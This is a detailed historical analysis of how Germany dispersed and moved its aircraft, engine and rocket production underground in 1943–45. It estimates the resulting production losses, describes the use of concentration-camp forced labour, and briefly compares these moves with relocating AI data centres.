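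American commanders overestimated the damage from successful raids and often did not send bombers back soon, because they believed the plant was finished. German managers feared a second attack before they could dig out their machines and move them. In July and August 1944, American bombers dropped more tons of bombs on the aircraft industry each month than they had in February, but by then much of the industry had moved.

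## How long did it take Germany to put factories underground?

Germany took about five months to get a first product out of existing tunnels, and about nine months at Kahla, where it had to enlarge an old clay mine. It never finished the giant concrete factories it began in 1944. Moving machines underground was often quicker than providing reliable power, water, fresh air and rail transport, which some sites still lacked when the war ended.

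Industrialists had never liked working underground. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, they changed their minds because workers were losing so much time to air-raid alerts. Another reason was that dispersed plants depended on railways that the Allies were bombing, and parts from different sources did not always fit. Göring complained that even the wheels of a landing gear sometimes failed to match. Bringing the work back together above ground would have recreated the old targets, so the government looked for mines and tunnels and paid to move factories into them.

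| Project | Type of site | Order or start of work | First output | State at the end of the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittelwerk, near Nordhausen | Existing tunnels | August 1943 | January or February 1944 | Worked until transport failed in April 1945 |
| "Goldfisch", near Heidelberg | Gypsum mine | Spring 1944 | Machines moved in late summer 1944 | Air attacks had stopped work; own power and water supplies unfinished |
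| BMW, Markirch | Railway tunnel | March 1944 | None of any importance | Abandoned in autumn 1944 |
| Kahla, Thuringia | Clay mine, extended with new tunnels | April 1944 | Early 1945 | Had completed 15 to 26 aircraft |
| Kaufering and Mühldorf, Bavaria | New concrete bunkers | April 1944 | None | About half built |

### The search for sites

Hitler talked about bomb-proof factories as early as April 1943, but the aircraft industry had no agreed list of sites until February 1944. *Zwangsarbeit von KZ-Häftlingen in der Rüstungsindustrie* (Brückler 2017), a Vienna master's thesis on forced labour in these projects, attributes much of the delay to rivalry between agencies. In September 1943 the Air Ministry set up a staff of engineers, architects and geologists to find caves. Speer's ministry was also looking, and so was the SS, which had earlier explored caves for storing food and works of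 art. Several agencies sometimes inspected the same cave.

The aircraft industry suffered most from this because it was the one arms sector that Speer did not yet control. When Göring asked him in October to build bomb-proof factories for the air force, Speer showed little interest. The agencies formed a joint staff only on 21 February 1944, and it chose its first projects within three days. The aircraft industry therefore took about five months to find a site, as long as the rocket programme took to find one, equip it and start production.

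The Fighter Staff then handed its 20 largest underground projects to the SS, under Hans Kammler, the head of SS construction. Kammler's office sorted them into "A" projects, which adapted existing spaces, and larger "B" projects, which needed new tunnels. According to Shepherd's *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica*, at least 25 underground projects were in planning or construction from 1944 onwards. At Porta Westfalica, a gorge in north-western Germany, the SS planned five factories, starting from nineteenth-century sandstone quarries. It only partly built them, according to Gedenkstätte Porta Westfalica's *Underground armaments factories*.

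### Mittelwerk: tunnels that were already there

On the night of 17–18 August 1943, British bombers hit Peenemünde, the research station on the Baltic where the German army was developing the V-2 rocket. By 22 August Hitler had ordered rocket production into caves or other protected sites, and wanted concentration-camp prisoners to build them. Officials first planned to move production to occupied Poland, but then chose a hill near Nordhausen in central Germany, where a company had been digging tunnels since 1936. The government was using the tunnels to store fuel and other critical supplies.

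The first prisoners arrived on 28 August, ten days after the raid. Crews began installing machine tools in September, and the new plant, Mittelwerk, delivered its first rockets in January or February 1944. First output therefore took about five months.

Full production took much longer. The plant's director, Georg Rickhey, estimated that it made 50 rockets in January and February together, 150 in March, 300 in May and 850 in December. Records from Speer's ministry give 618 for December. The Survey considers the plant ready for full-time production in August 1944, a year after Hitler's order. Time to recovery is not a useful measure here, because Peenemünde had been a pilot plant making about 30 rockets a month and the planners wanted 2,000.

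The tunnels, a fault in the rocket and the workers' inexperience all slowed the rise in output. Early in 1944 about 80 percent of the rockets fired burst in the air before reaching their target, and engineers took three months to correct the fault. In June Hitler cut the production target to 156 a month until they had fixed it. Rickhey estimated that the hundredth rocket took 17,000 hours of labour and the thousandth 7,500. By his figures, Mittelwerk reached its thousandth in July.

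The site was exceptionally good, with excellent ventilation and lighting. Two main tunnels, each about 1,700 metres long and 11 metres wide, ran through the hill under 40 to 60 metres of rock, and 47 cross-tunnels connected them. Railway tracks ran into both main tunnels, so workers could load finished rockets out of sight. The Survey says the tunnels needed only minor changes, which is hard to reconcile with Brückler's account of more than 10,000 prisoners labouring to extend them. The American investigators may have seen the finished tunnels and known little of how the prisoners had made them.

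Once Mittelwerk was working, it could start making another weapon quickly. In July 1944 it began assembling V-1 flying bombs, which Volkswagen had been making at Fallersleben. Rickhey estimated that Mittelwerk made 300 that month and 1,400 in November, by which time it was making more than Fallersleben. Volkswagen kept its own line going until February 1945, which avoided the stoppage that most relocations caused. Combined monthly output rose from 2,100 in July to 2,800 in December.

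Junkers was less fortunate. It moved production of its newest piston engine and its jet engine into the northern half of the same tunnels, and told the Survey that the move had set back production by three months. It is unclear whether the company meant a delay of three months or the loss of three months' output. Either would be a considerable loss, given that Junkers did not have to dig the tunnels itself. But by December the combined output of all Junkers engines was the highest it had ever been.

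Mittelwerk relied on two power stations about 16 kilometres away for its electricity and on a single factory at Jenbach in Austria for the rockets' fuel pumps. The Allies never attacked Mittelwerk directly and failed to recognise the importance of Jenbach. The Survey thought that bombing the power stations would have stopped production for a while. Mittelwerk's record therefore shows that the plant was very hard to destroy from the air, but gives much less evidence of how it would have coped with a determined attack on its supplies.

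### Goldfisch: a mine without its own power or water

In the spring of 1944, the engine-maker Daimler-Benz received orders to move much of its plant at Genshagen, south of Berlin, into a gypsum mine at Neckarelz, near Heidelberg. The mine, code-named Goldfisch, would make crankshafts, cylinder heads and connecting rods for engines assembled at Genshagen. It was to hold 2,500 machine tools and 7,000 workers in about 46,000 square metres (500,000 square feet) of usable space.

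That was ample room, but the entrance was 30 metres up a hillside and only a primitive road led to it. Builders later laid a railway spur halfway up the slope, from where a lift would carry goods the rest of the way, but they didn't finish the lift until the beginning of 1945. The entrance then proved too small for the people and materials passing through, so they had to make another.

Inside the mine, the SS construction staff had to level the ground and install ventilation, electricity and sanitation. The air stayed so damp that it harmed the machine tools. Managers tried to ventilate it with unheated air, often by leaving the entrances open, and the cold draughts made many workers ill. In one tunnel, falling rock killed people and damaged machines. The Survey concluded that precision work on engine parts was almost impossible in these conditions.

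The builders planned an underground power supply but never built it, so the factory shared a grid with local residents. Whenever bombs damaged the local power plants, the machines under the hill stopped. The builders never finished the barracks, so workers lodged in nearby towns. They also left a pumping station on the river Neckar unfinished.

On 23 March 1945, heavy bombers attacked the railway bridge near the mine and damaged the power cables, the main water plant, the access road and the railway. Some bombs fell on the hill above the factory but only shook loose a few rocks. Low-flying aircraft were also attacking trains and lorries in the area that spring, and work became impossible.

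Daimler-Benz's managers told the Survey that a plant under air attack, even an underground one, needed at least its own power, water, forge and foundry. They said it should also assemble its own products and have underground transport for workers and materials. They called working underground without all this "a hopeless undertaking". The managers had reason to blame the site, since the SS had built it and they had only run it. But the damage of 23 March supports their view, because the mine survived and the factory still couldn't work.

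Other mines had different faults. Büssing, which built engines under licence from Daimler-Benz, moved some of its work into a salt mine where the lift shaft was too narrow for the larger machines. Crews had to take these apart to get them down and damaged some on the way, and the damp then began to corrode them. Yet a Junkers plant in another salt mine, at Tarthun near Magdeburg, had good air because the pure salt walls absorbed moisture. Its 2,400 workers built parts of aircraft, and some complete ones, nearly 500 metres below ground. The main difficulty there was that the lift was so small that shifts had to be on the move all the time. Conditions evidently varied so much between salt mines that planners could not have judged from a survey of floor space which ones could hold a factory.

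### BMW's move to Alsace and back

BMW fared worse, because it spent months moving into a tunnel that the Allies were about to reach. In March 1944 officials decided to move aircraft-engine production from Allach, in Munich, to a railway tunnel at Markirch in Alsace. BMW began moving in June, the month of the Normandy landings, and finished in September after great difficulty with transport. Before it could produce much there, the Allied advance forced it to leave. It moved the machines back to scattered sites around Munich, finishing in November, eight months after the decision to move to Markirch.

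The Survey says BMW lost several thousand engines to this move, more than it had lost to the earlier bombing. The Survey's monthly figures can be used to estimate this loss and compare it with the one at Genshagen, where Daimler-Benz was bombed in July and moved its machine shop underground in late summer.

| Engines produced, 1944 | BMW, Allach | Daimler-Benz, Genshagen |
|---|---|---|
| May | 1,000 | 1,211 |
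| June | 620 | 1,202 |
| July | 445 | 1,200 |
| August | 543 | 450 |
| September | 710 | 700 |
| October | 325 | 410 |
| November | 310 | 602 |
| December | 526 | 700 |

If Allach had kept making 1,000 engines a month, it would have produced 7,000 from June to December. It produced 3,479, a loss of about 3,500 engines, or 3.5 months of output. Bombers also hit the plant heavily in May, and the Survey could not separate that raid's effect from the move's. But two earlier raids, in March and December 1943, had reduced output by only about 400 and 200 engines, which suggests that the move caused most of the loss.

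At Genshagen, where the old rate was 1,200 engines a month, the same calculation gives a loss of about 3,100 engines from August to December, or 2.6 months of output. The raid probably caused much of the first drop. The underground machine shop matters more for the later shortfall, because output in December was still only 58 percent of the old rate. The Survey calls the arrangement with the mine "exceedingly awkward" but puts the recovery at 70 percent, perhaps because it counted only one type of engine.

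Neither plant had recovered by the end of the year, so both losses were still growing. The head of the industry's engine committee reported in September that bombs had destroyed only about 5 percent of its machine tools. BMW, at least, might well have produced more engines in 1944 by keeping its machines in Munich and repairing the buildings than it did by moving to Alsace. But nobody could be sure of that in March, when the bombing was getting heavier.

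BMW's Allach works had a second destination. According to museum-digital, an online catalogue of museum collections, Speer, the air force and the SS agreed early in 1944 to put the works inside a hill at Happurg, east of Nuremberg. They wanted to dig a grid of new tunnels there, in a layer of sandstone up to 50 metres thick. Work began only in July, after BMW had started moving to Markirch.

### Kahla: nine months to a first aircraft

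The Survey describes the works at Kahla and nearby Kamsdorf, in Thuringia, as Germany's largest underground production complex. Fritz Sauckel, who ran both the region and the Nazi forced-labour programme, proposed it to Göring on 8 March 1944. Work started in a former china-clay mine on 11 April, and the Fighter Staff expected production in August.

Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, gives the most detailed account of what went wrong at Kahla, though its article is unsigned and some of its figures should be treated with caution. The factory was still not ready in October. The builders had not laid a branch railway early enough, and Sauckel kept interfering. He allegedly had the contractors' air-conditioning ducts taken out. Hitler also changed what the factory would make. It was supposed to build piston-engined fighters, but in September he suggested adding BMW engines, and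 on 12 October he switched it to the Me 262 jet.

Messerschmitt started making some components in makeshift bunkers beside the hill because the tunnels were unfinished. Final assembly began in January 1945, nine months after digging began. The Survey, however, says production was due to start in March, with a target of 1,000 aircraft a month by the end of the year. Both dates could be right if workers assembled a few aircraft before the main line was ready. When American troops arrived on 12 April, a year and a day after work began, Kahla had completed an estimated 15 to 26 aircraft.

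According to the article, the factory had 75 tunnels totalling 32 kilometres and about 30,000 square metres of floor space. These figures can't both describe finished workshops, because the tunnels would then have averaged less than a metre wide. The length may come from the plans, or crews may have fitted out only a small part of what they dug.

Kahla was also easy to find. The factory had a 1,250-metre runway on top of the hill and a lift to carry finished jets up to it. Allied photo interpreters had marked the workshops and tunnel entrances on a photograph taken on 26 December 1944, before final assembly began. Bartuschka's *Das NS-Rüstungswerk REIMAHG im Walpersberg bei Kahla* reproduces a later reconnaissance photograph that clearly shows the runway, lift and assembly bunkers. Messerschmitt's forest factories, by contrast, largely escaped detection.

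Messerschmitt had more success at St. Georgen in Austria. The historian Perz describes the tunnels there as the company's largest underground site in operation by the spring of 1945. So descriptions of Kahla as the largest are based mainly on what its planners hoped to build.

### Bunkers that never produced anything

The most ambitious scheme was to build new factories under domes of reinforced concrete. Its model was the German navy's submarine pens, which had roofs 12 feet (3.7 metres) thick. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) says Allied bombs did not penetrate these roofs during attacks on the bases in 1942 and 1943. The factory domes were to be much stronger, with 6 to 9 metres of concrete over three or four floors. Each would stand about 24 metres high, and its curve would help deflect bombs.

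Xaver Dorsch, who headed the Organisation Todt, the state's military construction agency, won support for the idea while Speer was ill in early 1944. On 21 April Hitler ordered six such factories. At the end of the war, the two at Kaufering and Mühldorf were about half complete. Each had a planned floor area of about 93,000 square metres. According to Brückler, the other four never got beyond earthworks.

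If half of the structure had taken a year to build, all of it would have taken about two years, before anyone installed a machine. That estimate may be too high for normal conditions, because steel and cement ran short in the last months, or too low, because a half-finished dome still needs power, ventilation and equipment. At Kaufering, the building sites for two of the three planned bunkers closed before the end of the war, and work on the third, code-named Weingut II, stopped in April 1945.

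### Underground building compared with forest building

At the Survey's request, Messerschmitt officials compared their forest factory at Gauting, near Munich, with their underground plant at Kematen. This comparison is the most direct evidence of how much time building underground added, because the same company was building both plants during the war.

| | Gauting, forest | Kematen, underground |
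|---|---|---|
| Planned building time | 2 months | 8 months |
| Actual building time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Productive area planned | 5,600 m² | 4,200 m² |
| Productive area built | 5,600 m² | 2,500 m² |
| Other area planned | 9,300 m² | 3,900 m² |
| Other area built | 9,300 m² | None |
| Cost | RM 700,000 | RM 4,076,000 |
| Production workers | 1,200 | 729 |
| Working time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

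The forest factory at Gauting gained about 2,800 square metres of productive space a month, eleven times as much as the underground factory at Kematen, which gained about 250. Each productive square metre cost about RM 126 at Gauting and RM 1,625 at Kematen, or thirteen times as much. The article's estimates for Kahla, RM 30 million and 30,000 square metres, give a cost of about RM 1,000 per square metre. Two sites are too few to give a general ratio, but the gap between Gauting and Kematen is so large that only very different sites would reverse it.

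Kematen did save its workers from interruptions. If they worked the 72-hour week that Saur had imposed, 50 lost hours a month came to about 16 percent of working time. The following calculation shows how long an underground plant would need to make up for its late start. Suppose both kinds of plant have the same capacity, the forest one opens after two months and works at 84 percent of that capacity, and the underground one opens after ten months and works at 100 percent. After *t* months, their total outputs are equal when

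0.84 × (*t* − 2) = *t* − 10

which gives *t* = 52. The underground plant would catch up after more than four years. This leaves out the chance that bombers would find the forest plant and burn it down, which is the main reason for going underground at all. So the comparison favours the forest only while the enemy doesn't know where to look.

### How much space Germany gained

Five underground sites for which floor areas are available had a total of roughly 209,000 square metres. Mittelwerk and the Junkers works beside it accounted for 111,000, Goldfisch for 46,000, Kahla for 30,000, Tarthun for 19,000 and Kematen for 2,500. This total is a minimum for the country, because it leaves out St. Georgen, Porta Westfalica and many smaller places. It also includes space at Goldfisch and Kahla that workers could not use properly.

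Brückler gives a planned area of up to 800,000 square metres for the bunker factories, apparently for all six together. With the five underground sites, the total comes to about a million square metres, of which roughly a fifth was available for production by the end of the war. None of that available space was in a bunker, and more than half of it was in the hill at Nordhausen, where crews had begun digging three years before the war.

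The airframe companies alone had about 3.9 million square metres of floor space in October 1944, according to the Survey's rough figures. The five sites had about 5 percent as much, and much of that was used to make engines, rockets and flying bombs. Even counting the missing sites, most German aircraft production must still have been above ground when the war ended.

### The prisoners who did the work

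The Germans could build underground at this speed only because they forced concentration-camp prisoners to do most of the digging and let thousands of them die. By 1944 Germany was desperately short of labour, and the SS had so much influence over the building programme because it controlled the camps. Brückler calls the prisoners an indispensable condition for the Air Ministry's underground plans.

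At Mittelwerk, the first prisoners slept in tents outside the hill and later on straw inside the tunnels. They worked twelve-hour shifts at great speed, with too little food and hardly any sanitation. Between 570 and 721 prisoners died each month from December 1943 to March 1944, about one in twenty of the workforce. Kammler is said to have told his staff to ignore the deaths and finish the work as fast as possible. The order is reported in a booklet on the later war-crimes trial, so its wording is uncertain, but the death figures are consistent with it.

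Rickhey estimated that Mittelwerk made 200 rockets from January to March 1944. At least 1,700 prisoners died there in those three months. Speer visited the site and wrote to thank Kammler for his work.

Deaths fell between May 1944 and January 1945, when the digging was over and the managers needed people who could work accurately at machines. Conditions remained terrible. The Survey found that about 6,000 slave labourers worked on the rockets and flying bombs alongside some 3,100 Germans, and that about 20,000 people lived in the camp outside the tunnels.

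Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern reports that the SS brought about 23,500 prisoners, most of them Jewish, to the camps around Kaufering to build the bunkers. Kahla had about 15,000 workers in early 1945, two-thirds of them slave or foreign labourers. Across Germany, more than a third of all concentration-camp prisoners fit for work were soon working to move industry underground.

This system also damaged production. So many prisoners died at Mittelwerk that the factory constantly had to replace its workers, and managers struggled to maintain standards. Some prisoners resisted through sabotage. A prisoner could ruin one of the delicate control devices in the rocket's tail by letting dust get inside.

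## How many aircraft did dispersal cost Germany?

Dispersal probably reduced German aircraft production by around 9,000 between July 1943 and December 1944, or about four months of output at the late-1943 rate. That figure is half the loss that the US Strategic Bombing Survey attributed to bombing and dispersal together. Both the total and the decision to halve it are uncertain. Using other official plans as the baseline would give anything from about 4,000 to 13,000 aircraft. The Survey thought that Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had not dispersed.

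### Why output rose during the move

German factories more than doubled their monthly aircraft deliveries, from about 1,900 in February 1944 to 4,007 in July. From March to July, American bombers dropped about 30,000 tons of bombs on the industry, more than twice as much as in the whole war until then. During the same months, firms were moving their work to hundreds of new sites.

Starting from February makes the increase look larger, because raids had already cut output by then. Factories had made 2,337 aircraft in July 1943, so output rose 71 percent over the full year.

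Most of the increase also came from the programmes of 1943 and the parts that had piled up that autumn. The August programme called for 4,937 aircraft in July 1944, and the October programme for 5,404. In December Hitler cut the fighter programme to make room for a four-engined bomber, but by then the materials for the earlier programmes were already moving through the factories. Output in July 1944 was a record, but it was 26 percent below the October programme's target.

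The shift to small fighters explains only a small part of the rise. The total weight of airframes produced rose by 98 percent between February and July, so the average aircraft was only about 6 percent lighter. Building fighters also saved less work than the difference in weight suggests. The Survey estimated that an aircraft's cost rose with its weight to the power of two-thirds. By this rule, the airframe of a Ju 88 bomber cost 2.8 times as much as that of an Me-109, though it weighed 4.6 times as much. The change in mix matters more over a longer period, because fighters went from 18 percent of airframe weight in December 1942 to 72 percent two years later.

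Saur also raised the output of complete aircraft slightly by giving them priority over spare parts. The Survey's productivity figures allow for spares equal to 20 percent of airframe weight in 1943 and 15 percent in 1944. If total work had stayed the same, this change would have produced about 4 percent more complete aircraft (1.20 ÷ 1.15). It also left the air force with fewer parts to repair damaged aircraft.

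The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, later wrote in Outlook India that attacks on aircraft plants had been "sadly useless". He credited relocation and more determined management in 1944 with raising fighter output after the bombing. The Survey's aircraft specialists thought the attacks had been well worth making. They compared output with the plan, whereas Galbraith compared it with earlier output.

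Company audits give some reason to doubt the importance of new management. In *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, Budraß, Scherner and Streb used the annual audits of seven companies that represented about half of Germany's aircraft producers. They concluded that the crucial changes behind the upswing in aircraft production had happened before the war. They studied the whole boom usually credited to Speer, so their conclusion doesn't settle what caused the jump in the spring of 1944. But it fits the Survey's view that nobody could have doubled aircraft production in five months unless most of the preparation had already been done.

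### The estimate of 18,492 aircraft

The Survey's staff estimated the loss by joining parts of successive official programmes into one curve of planned output, then subtracting what the factories had delivered.

| Type | Planned minus actual output, July 1943–December 1944 |
|---|---|
| Single-engined fighters | 11,662 |
| Twin-engined fighters | 2,691 |
| Bombers | 1,170 |
| Transports | 1,380 |
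| Trainers | 1,128 |
| Gliders and other types | 461 |
| Total | 18,492 |

Factories delivered about 53,000 aircraft in those 18 months. Adding the loss gives planned output of about 71,500, or 3,970 a month, so the industry met 74 percent of its plan.

The Survey's "best estimate" was that about half the loss came from the destruction of airframe plants and the other half from dispersal and the inefficiency that followed it. An even split puts the loss from dispersal at 9,246 aircraft.

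| Monthly output used for comparison | Aircraft a month | Months lost through dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Planned output, July 1943–December 1944 | 3,970 | 2.3 |
| Actual output over the same period | 2,940 | 3.1 |
| Actual output, July–December 1943 | 2,172 | 4.3 |

The last row is the relevant one because this report measures lost output in months of production at the pre-move rate. It still can't be compared directly with the Soviet aircraft industry's loss of 1.1 to 2.3 months, because the Soviet estimate counted only output below the rate that factories had already reached in the summer of 1941. Measured that way, Germany lost very little, since output in January and February 1944 was only about 400 aircraft below the late-1943 rate and then rose well above it. Almost all of the German loss is growth that planners expected but did not get.

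The Survey's summary also puts total fighter production for the 18 months at 45,800, which is almost certainly wrong, because its own monthly figures suggest about 35,000. The larger number matches the output of all combat aircraft, including bombers. Factories built 35,394 combat aircraft in 1944 and about 10,400 in late 1943, if combat types made up the same share of output then as in 1943 as a whole. Somebody at the Survey, or somebody retyping the report later, probably wrote "fighter" instead of "combat". With the corrected total, the 14,353 missing fighters are 29 percent of the planned number rather than 24 percent.

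### Could Germany have built the planned aircraft?

The estimate depends on the plan being attainable. The Survey considered its combined curve realistic, and Frydag, who headed the industry's main committee, said that only bombing and its indirect effects had kept the firms from meeting it. He was not a neutral witness, because any other explanation would have reflected badly on him. But output had stayed close to the plan from 1942 until the autumn raids of 1943, and the industry still had slack capacity.

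The plans for 1944, however, were harder to meet than the earlier ones, which had been easy. The Survey describes the growth in the August and October 1943 programmes as a "realistic maximum". Messerschmitt complained that Göring and Milch had failed to supply the workers, materials and machine tools these programmes required. If he was right, the firms would have missed some of their targets even without air raids.

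The programmes of July, September and December 1944 were less realistic, and the Survey itself calls them "fantasy". The July programme set a target of raising monthly output by 60 percent in six months, from 4,168 aircraft to 6,650, but factories made only 3,179 in January 1945. If the last part of the Survey's curve is based on these targets, its estimate of the loss is too high, but perhaps not by much, because the July programme's target for the second half of 1944 was only about 1,800 aircraft higher than that of the December 1943 programme.

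A bigger uncertainty is which of the 1943 programmes to use. The next table gives the estimated loss under each. The Survey gives the programmes at six-month intervals, so the calculation assumes steady growth between those dates. The October and December programmes start in January 1944, so their figures for the second half of 1943 start from the August programme's July target.

| Programme | Planned output, July 1943–December 1944 | Shortfall | Half the shortfall, in months of late-1943 output |
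|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | 60,700 | 7,900 | 1.8 |
| December 1943 | 68,200 | 15,400 | 3.5 |
| Survey's combined curve | 71,500 | 18,500 | 4.3 |
| August 1943 | 74,100 | 21,300 | 4.9 |
| October 1943 | 78,400 | 25,500 | 5.9 |

This calculation swaps the April and August totals in the Survey's table. As printed, the August programme's total for July 1944 is 3,850 aircraft, which is fewer than the 4,127 fighters and bombers it lists for that month.

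The April programme gives the smallest loss because planners still wanted only a modest increase, and the industry beat the programme's July 1944 target. The October programme gives the largest loss, but Hitler's cut in December makes it a poor baseline for 1944. The most plausible range for the total shortfall is therefore roughly 15,000 to 21,000 aircraft, and the Survey's figure is near the middle.

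Bombing and dispersal did not cause all of that shortfall, although the method attributes all of it to them. For example, the planners had hoped that the Me 262 jet would increase output of twin-engined fighters in 1944, but its engine was late. That summer they also decided to concentrate on defensive aircraft and build fewer of other types. French factories, which made transports and trainers for Germany, delivered 1,285 aircraft in 1943 and 502 in 1944, when Allied armies were overrunning France. Transports, trainers, gliders and other minor types account for 2,969 aircraft, or 16 percent, of the shortfall.

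The true shortfall may instead have been larger than 18,492 if officials inflated their production records, as some suspected when so many fighters seemed to be missing.

### How much of the loss came from dispersal?

The Survey shows no calculation behind its even split, which is an informed judgement by people who had visited the plants. Its chapter on the structure of the industry suggests that dispersal may well have reduced aircraft production more than direct bombing did, and the summary describes the effect of the direct attacks as an open question. The investigators also had no statistics on how much factory floor space was damaged and when. If dispersal caused between 30 and 70 percent of the lost production, Germany built between 5,500 and 12,900 fewer aircraft because of it.

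By the end of February 1944, when the general dispersal order had only just gone out, German output was already about 5,700 aircraft behind the December 1943 programme. Some firms had moved earlier, but most of this early shortfall must have come from bombs or other causes. The remaining shortfall, about 12,800 aircraft, arose from March to December. To have caused half of the whole shortfall, dispersal would have to account for more than 70 percent of that remainder.

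Another check uses the number of workers. Frydag estimated that the dispersed industry needed 20 percent more workers, mainly for transport, handling materials, inspection and chasing late parts. If labour limited output, the same workforce could have built 20 percent more aircraft in concentrated plants. Factories built about 35,900 aircraft from March to December 1944, so the loss would be about 7,200 aircraft, or 3.3 months of output at the late-1943 rate.

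That is reasonably close to 9,246, given that it leaves out production lost during the moves. It also assumes the industry was fully dispersed from the start of March, which makes it too high for the spring. Both estimates rely on the opinions of people who knew the industry, so their agreement is only modest support. Still, a loss of several thousand aircraft seems much more likely than one of a few hundred.

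### Would Germany have lost fewer aircraft by staying put?

The Survey concluded that Germany would probably have lost as much production, or more, if it had not dispersed its industry. If that is right, dispersal caused no net loss, because without it direct damage would have reduced output by at least the same 9,246 aircraft.

No calculation backs this judgement either, but the timing of the raids supports it. Almost four-fifths of the American bombs aimed at the aircraft industry fell after February 1944. According to Saur, bombs had by then damaged 75 percent of the factories making airframes or doing main assembly work. In the worst cases, they had damaged 75 percent of the buildings and 30 percent of the machines and tools. If firms had rebuilt everything in the same places, the bombers would have had large, familiar targets throughout the summer.

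Results at the engine plants were mixed. The Taucha works near Leipzig lost about 800 engines to a raid in July 1944, but after dispersing its production, the company regained its old peak by November and passed it in December. The Klöckner works in Hamburg lost about 700 engines when it moved to Brno in Czechoslovakia after a raid that summer. BMW lost more engines by moving to Alsace than it had to the earlier bombing.

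The case for not moving is stronger for plants whose machines survived. But repairing a plant in place made sense only if the bombers did not return soon, and in the spring of 1944 nobody could have known how often the Allies would bomb a damaged plant again.

Forcing the industry to move was a success for the Allies even if moving was Germany's best option. German planners had to choose between losing aircraft to bombing and losing them to the disruption of dispersal, and either loss helped the Allies. The Survey argued that strategic bombing would have been worthwhile if dispersal had been its only effect.

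### Workers, tools and quality

Extra workers were probably the largest continuing cost of dispersal. Frydag thought that indirect workers, who support production without making parts themselves, had risen from just over 40 percent of the workforce to just over 50 percent. A firm with 60 direct workers would then have needed 120 employees instead of 100, the same 20 percent increase. In company returns for October 1944, the share was 57 percent, which would mean 139 employees, though the firms may have defined indirect work more broadly than Frydag did.

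Daily output per worker rose from about one pound of airframe in 1941 to 1.5 pounds in the summer of 1943. Raids that autumn reduced it, and the Fighter Staff got it back up to only 1.4 pounds in July 1944, despite the 72-hour week. After July it fell substantially.

These figures overstate the decline somewhat, because a pound of fighter took more work than a pound of bomber. In August 1944, for example, Frydag ordered 20,000 workers to move from bomber plants to fighter production, which would have lowered the industry's output per worker, measured by weight, even if they had worked just as well as before. The figures also leave out the labour of the Organisation Todt and Speer's ministry crews who did the major repairs, because they were not counted in the aircraft industry's workforce.

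After adjusting for the size and number of aircraft, the Survey found American production 20 to 40 percent more efficient than German production from 1941 to 1943, and about 110 percent more efficient in 1944. Part of that gap opened because American factories were improving quickly. In Germany, dispersal had shortened production runs, and Milch thought this explained much of the industry's low efficiency.

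Each new site also needed jigs and tools. Tank said that Allied attacks had forced Focke-Wulf to spend 3 million hours building replacement jigs and tools even before the general dispersal order, equal to about 12 days' work for its entire October 1944 workforce. After the order, toolmakers had to equip hundreds of branch plants while still replacing what bombs had damaged. They could not keep up, which is partly why output missed its targets in the second half of 1944.

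Moving also cost Junkers about 50 million Reichsmarks by its own estimate, enough to pay for about 50 million hours of work at the ordinary wage of one mark an hour.

Heinkel believed that Saur had carried dispersal much too far, and a Junkers official, Cambeis, said the same about engines. Every site had to hold its own stock of materials, so the industry needed more materials than before. Design changes that had once gone to one plant now had to go to many, and managers found it almost impossible to introduce them efficiently.

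The effect on quality was smaller. The Survey found no conclusive evidence that production problems had reduced performance by more than 5 to 10 percent, and tests of captured aircraft in England in 1945 suggested that quality had held up until the end of the war. But some firms lacked proper equipment for heat-treating aluminium, and gaps appeared where sheets of the aircraft's skin met. The industry's main committee sent American wing panels round the factories to show workers how smooth a wing could be.

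Dispersal also left the Air Ministry short of inspectors. It suddenly had several times as many plants to inspect, so it let the companies' own inspectors accept parts on its behalf. Saur ordered an end to this, but it continued because there was nobody else to do the work. Production managers complained that the company inspectors were stricter than the ministry's had been, so the arrangement may have done little harm.

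Some faults that pilots noticed had nothing to do with dispersal. In the summer of 1944, factories cut the final running-in of engines from two hours to half an hour because fuel was short. They also stopped test-firing guns to save ammunition, and attached a tag warning the pilot to be careful with the first shots.

### When the railways failed

A concentrated plant moved most of its parts from one building to the next, while a dispersed company sometimes moved them several hundred miles and couldn't finish an aircraft until it had every kind of part.

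A calculation shows why this became dangerous. Suppose an assembly line needs deliveries from 11 sites, about the average number that replaced each main airframe plant. If each delivery has a 95 percent chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, the chance that all 11 do is 57 percent. If each has only an 80 percent chance, the chance that all 11 arrive on time falls to 9 percent.

German firms reduced this risk by keeping stocks and by making most parts in at least two places. With two independent sources for every part, the 9 percent would rise to 64 percent. A second source protects well against bombs that hit one factory at a time, but poorly against bombs that hit a marshalling yard that both suppliers ship through, because both deliveries then fail together.

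The makers of components show the difference. Vereinigte Deutsche Metallwerke, which made propellers and landing gear, had one plant in 1934 and about 19 by 1945. Its output of propeller blades and landing-gear wheels kept rising while its plants were being bombed and dispersed, and fell seriously only when transport began to fail in the last months of the war. Bosch, almost the only maker of magnetos for aircraft engines, scattered its Stuttgart work among 70 shops in the surrounding area. These shops were probably easier to supply than sites in distant regions, but their finished magnetos still had to reach engine plants all over Germany.

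It is hard to say when transport became the main limit on aircraft production. The Survey attributes most of the fall in output per worker after July 1944 to an overloaded transport system, but it found little evidence of critical shortages of engines, equipment or materials before the end of that year. Monthly output fell by 828 aircraft between July 1944 and January 1945, but 506 of these were bombers, whose production the government had deliberately cut. Output of single-engined fighters was only 118 lower in January than in July, though more than 500 lower than in September.

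The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* says that from the autumn of 1944, air attacks also knocked out the steel industry and substantially impaired the supply of electric power. This would have hurt concentrated factories too, so dispersal can't explain all of the collapse. But concentrated factories would have needed fewer trains to turn the parts they already had into aircraft.

Transport trouble also undermined the system of master jigs that had made dispersal possible. Companies had to send the jigs from site to site, but shipments became irregular and finally stopped. A wing shop could then keep working but produce wings that did not fit.

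By early 1945, final assembly plants could not get the engines, accessories and airframe sections they needed. In March the Nazi party took over many aircraft plants, hoping to manage them better, but failed completely. On 16 March the government cut its target for July 1945 to 1,815 aircraft, down from 6,174 three months earlier.

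## Which features of the wartime moves carry over to AI data centres?

The chips in an AI data centre would be easier to move than wartime machine tools, but the receiving site would be much harder to prepare because few places can supply enough power and cooling. The wartime governments had a milder version of this problem. Soviet crews took some aircraft factories apart in three or four days, but many evacuated plants lacked electricity, buildings or workers at their new sites.

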